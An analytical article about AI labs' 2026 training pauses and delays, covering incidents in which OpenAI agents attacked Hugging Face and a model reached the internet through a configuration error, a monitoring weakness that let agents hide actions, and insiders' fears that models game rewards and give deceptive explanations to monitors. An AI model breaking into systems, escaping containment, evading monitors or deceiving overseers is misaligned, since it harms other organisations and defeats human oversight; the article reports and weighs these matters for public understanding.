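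It is also hard to judge how cautious the delay was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli says OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Withholding it was the least OpenAI could do if serious harm was likely, but a real sacrifice for safety if harm was unlikely.

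### What carried on

The companies kept releasing other models. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause that Astra had helped cause. But OpenAI limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, two days into OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November.

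Competition also affected the research. In early September an unreleased OpenAI model produced what the company claimed was a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI tried the experiment after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded. Staff saw the result as a victory in a commercial race.

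Both companies were also preparing to list their shares on a stock exchange, and had filed the paperwork within about a week of each other in June. Some sceptics suspected that the companies wanted to postpone their listings for financial reasons and were using safety as an excuse. This does not fit Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. It announced the delay to its next model 11 days later, when the news could no longer reduce what it received for those shares. The announcement could still have lowered the share price, because the new shareholders were free to sell.

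A stock market listing could also make a company more careful. Investors may value a laboratory less if its agents keep breaking into other organizations' systems, so a company that cared only about its share price might still pause after an embarrassing incident. It would have less reason to delay a model that had not caused one.

### What insiders, rivals and the president said

In July, before OpenAI announced its August pause, more than 1,300 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower development, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying he feared that his employer and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

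In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed the same day that development should slow down. Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, although Siddiqui thought rivals might find it hard to agree on one.

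Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, but such a delay does not restrain a less cautious rival.

President Trump dismissed the warnings on 13 September, telling reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and hinting that the executives had other motives. In November he still opposed broad restrictions on AI, even after the Democrats' sweeping victories in the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

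On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies doubted whether their unreleased models were safe enough for the public. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, summarizes the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training. They worried that reinforcement learning was teaching models to game their rewards and bypass safeguards, and that the most advanced models were giving deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

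An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or withhold releases even when this was expensive. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Daily Sabah reported, neither company disputed the employees' description of the models.

Two dozen sources can't show how common such doubts are, particularly since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they do show that some insiders who have seen fast progress are alarmed by it, so not all insiders are complacent. Some employees told Axios that they feared executives would put profits before safety. Better forecasts by researchers would not remove that worry, because it is about pressure on executives.

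### Before or after an incident

When OpenAI made its August decisions, the attack on Hugging Face had already happened, but Astra had only shown signs of a dangerous ability. The September pause followed a breach that OpenAI's monitors caught and contained. In July, OpenAI had taken about a week to discover that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. The safeguards it added in between seem to have helped, though the September model also had more limited access.

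The same breach shows that OpenAI had trusted its new barriers too much. On 18 August it wrote that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. Thirty-three days later, a single configuration error gave a model that access. OpenAI was still putting the controls in place in August, so the breach was not a fair test of the finished design. Its later claims were more modest. In October it said only that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, and in November it did not claim that a breach was impossible.

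GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution before an incident, because OpenAI withheld the model after finding problems internally. Anthropic's delay in November is the clearest case. Amodei wrote that it "was not caused by any safety incidents" and that the company had decided to require more safety for the next generation of models than it had at the time. He almost certainly had the summer's incidents in mind, though, and they had probably made the decision easier to defend to staff and investors. Nine months before the delay, Anthropic had dropped its binding promise to pause, and it delayed this model even though a strong rival was close behind.

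OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic delayed its next model without any binding agreement that their rivals would slow down too. This suggests that misplaced trust in safeguards did more than competition to cause the failures of the summer. But pauses of a few weeks are limited evidence, because a company willing to stop for 11 days may still refuse to stop for a year if that would leave it permanently behind.

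### Who could have overruled the companies

Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who then decide, according to AINews. Jain's team could therefore argue against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but it needed the leaders to agree. In the same set of expert reactions, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the delay but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

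OpenAI also did not need outside approval to restart training. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

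Independent checks matter because conditions in public safety tests often differ from those inside the laboratory. Alan Chan told reporters in September that models running inside the companies may not have gone through much safety testing, and that the usual safeguards may be switched off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that Chan did not connect this with a specific incident.

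On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the "employee-level access" Altman promised in September. As OpenAI has described their tasks, the assessors will investigate and report but will not approve or stop training.

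Governments have so far added little enforcement power. The White House Accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on 29 September is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A court could do more, and in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents involving escaped agents and asked for an order requiring safeguards. The state's attorney general blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, and the companies' pauses are some of the evidence against it.

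In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a regulator that could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. He also wanted companies to assess the risks before each new training run, not just before a release.

### Planning for progress that comes too fast

OpenAI now has better means of stopping its models than it had in July. Its models and their safeguards must pass a review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and the most capable research models also stop if Control Room fails. These measures would help in a sudden emergency, but they don't settle what OpenAI should do if its next model is far more capable than it expected and has not yet done anything wrong.

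On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to understand and monitor it. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor the technology, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman endorsed the idea.

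Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. A model that typically gives the correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 25%, the perplexity is 4. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to about 2.2 or less.

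Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity is between 0.68 and 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2. He says he does not know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". This is an unusually frank admission of how little developers can foresee, and a reason to base a limit on general progress instead of waiting for a particular dangerous ability.

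In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out a serious practical flaw in the measure. Laboratories divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for all its tokens add up to 70 for each model. If the first divides the passage into 90 tokens and the second into 105, they average 0.78 and 0.67 per token. A limit of 0.7 would stop the second model but not the first. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but the laboratories would still have to test their models on the same text.

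According to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable in other ways, which is presumably why he wants to combine it with other measurements. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

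Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass people, but they did not say who would enforce them. Amodei's plan for Anthropic does include a date. The company will decide in January whether its security is good enough to begin pretraining.
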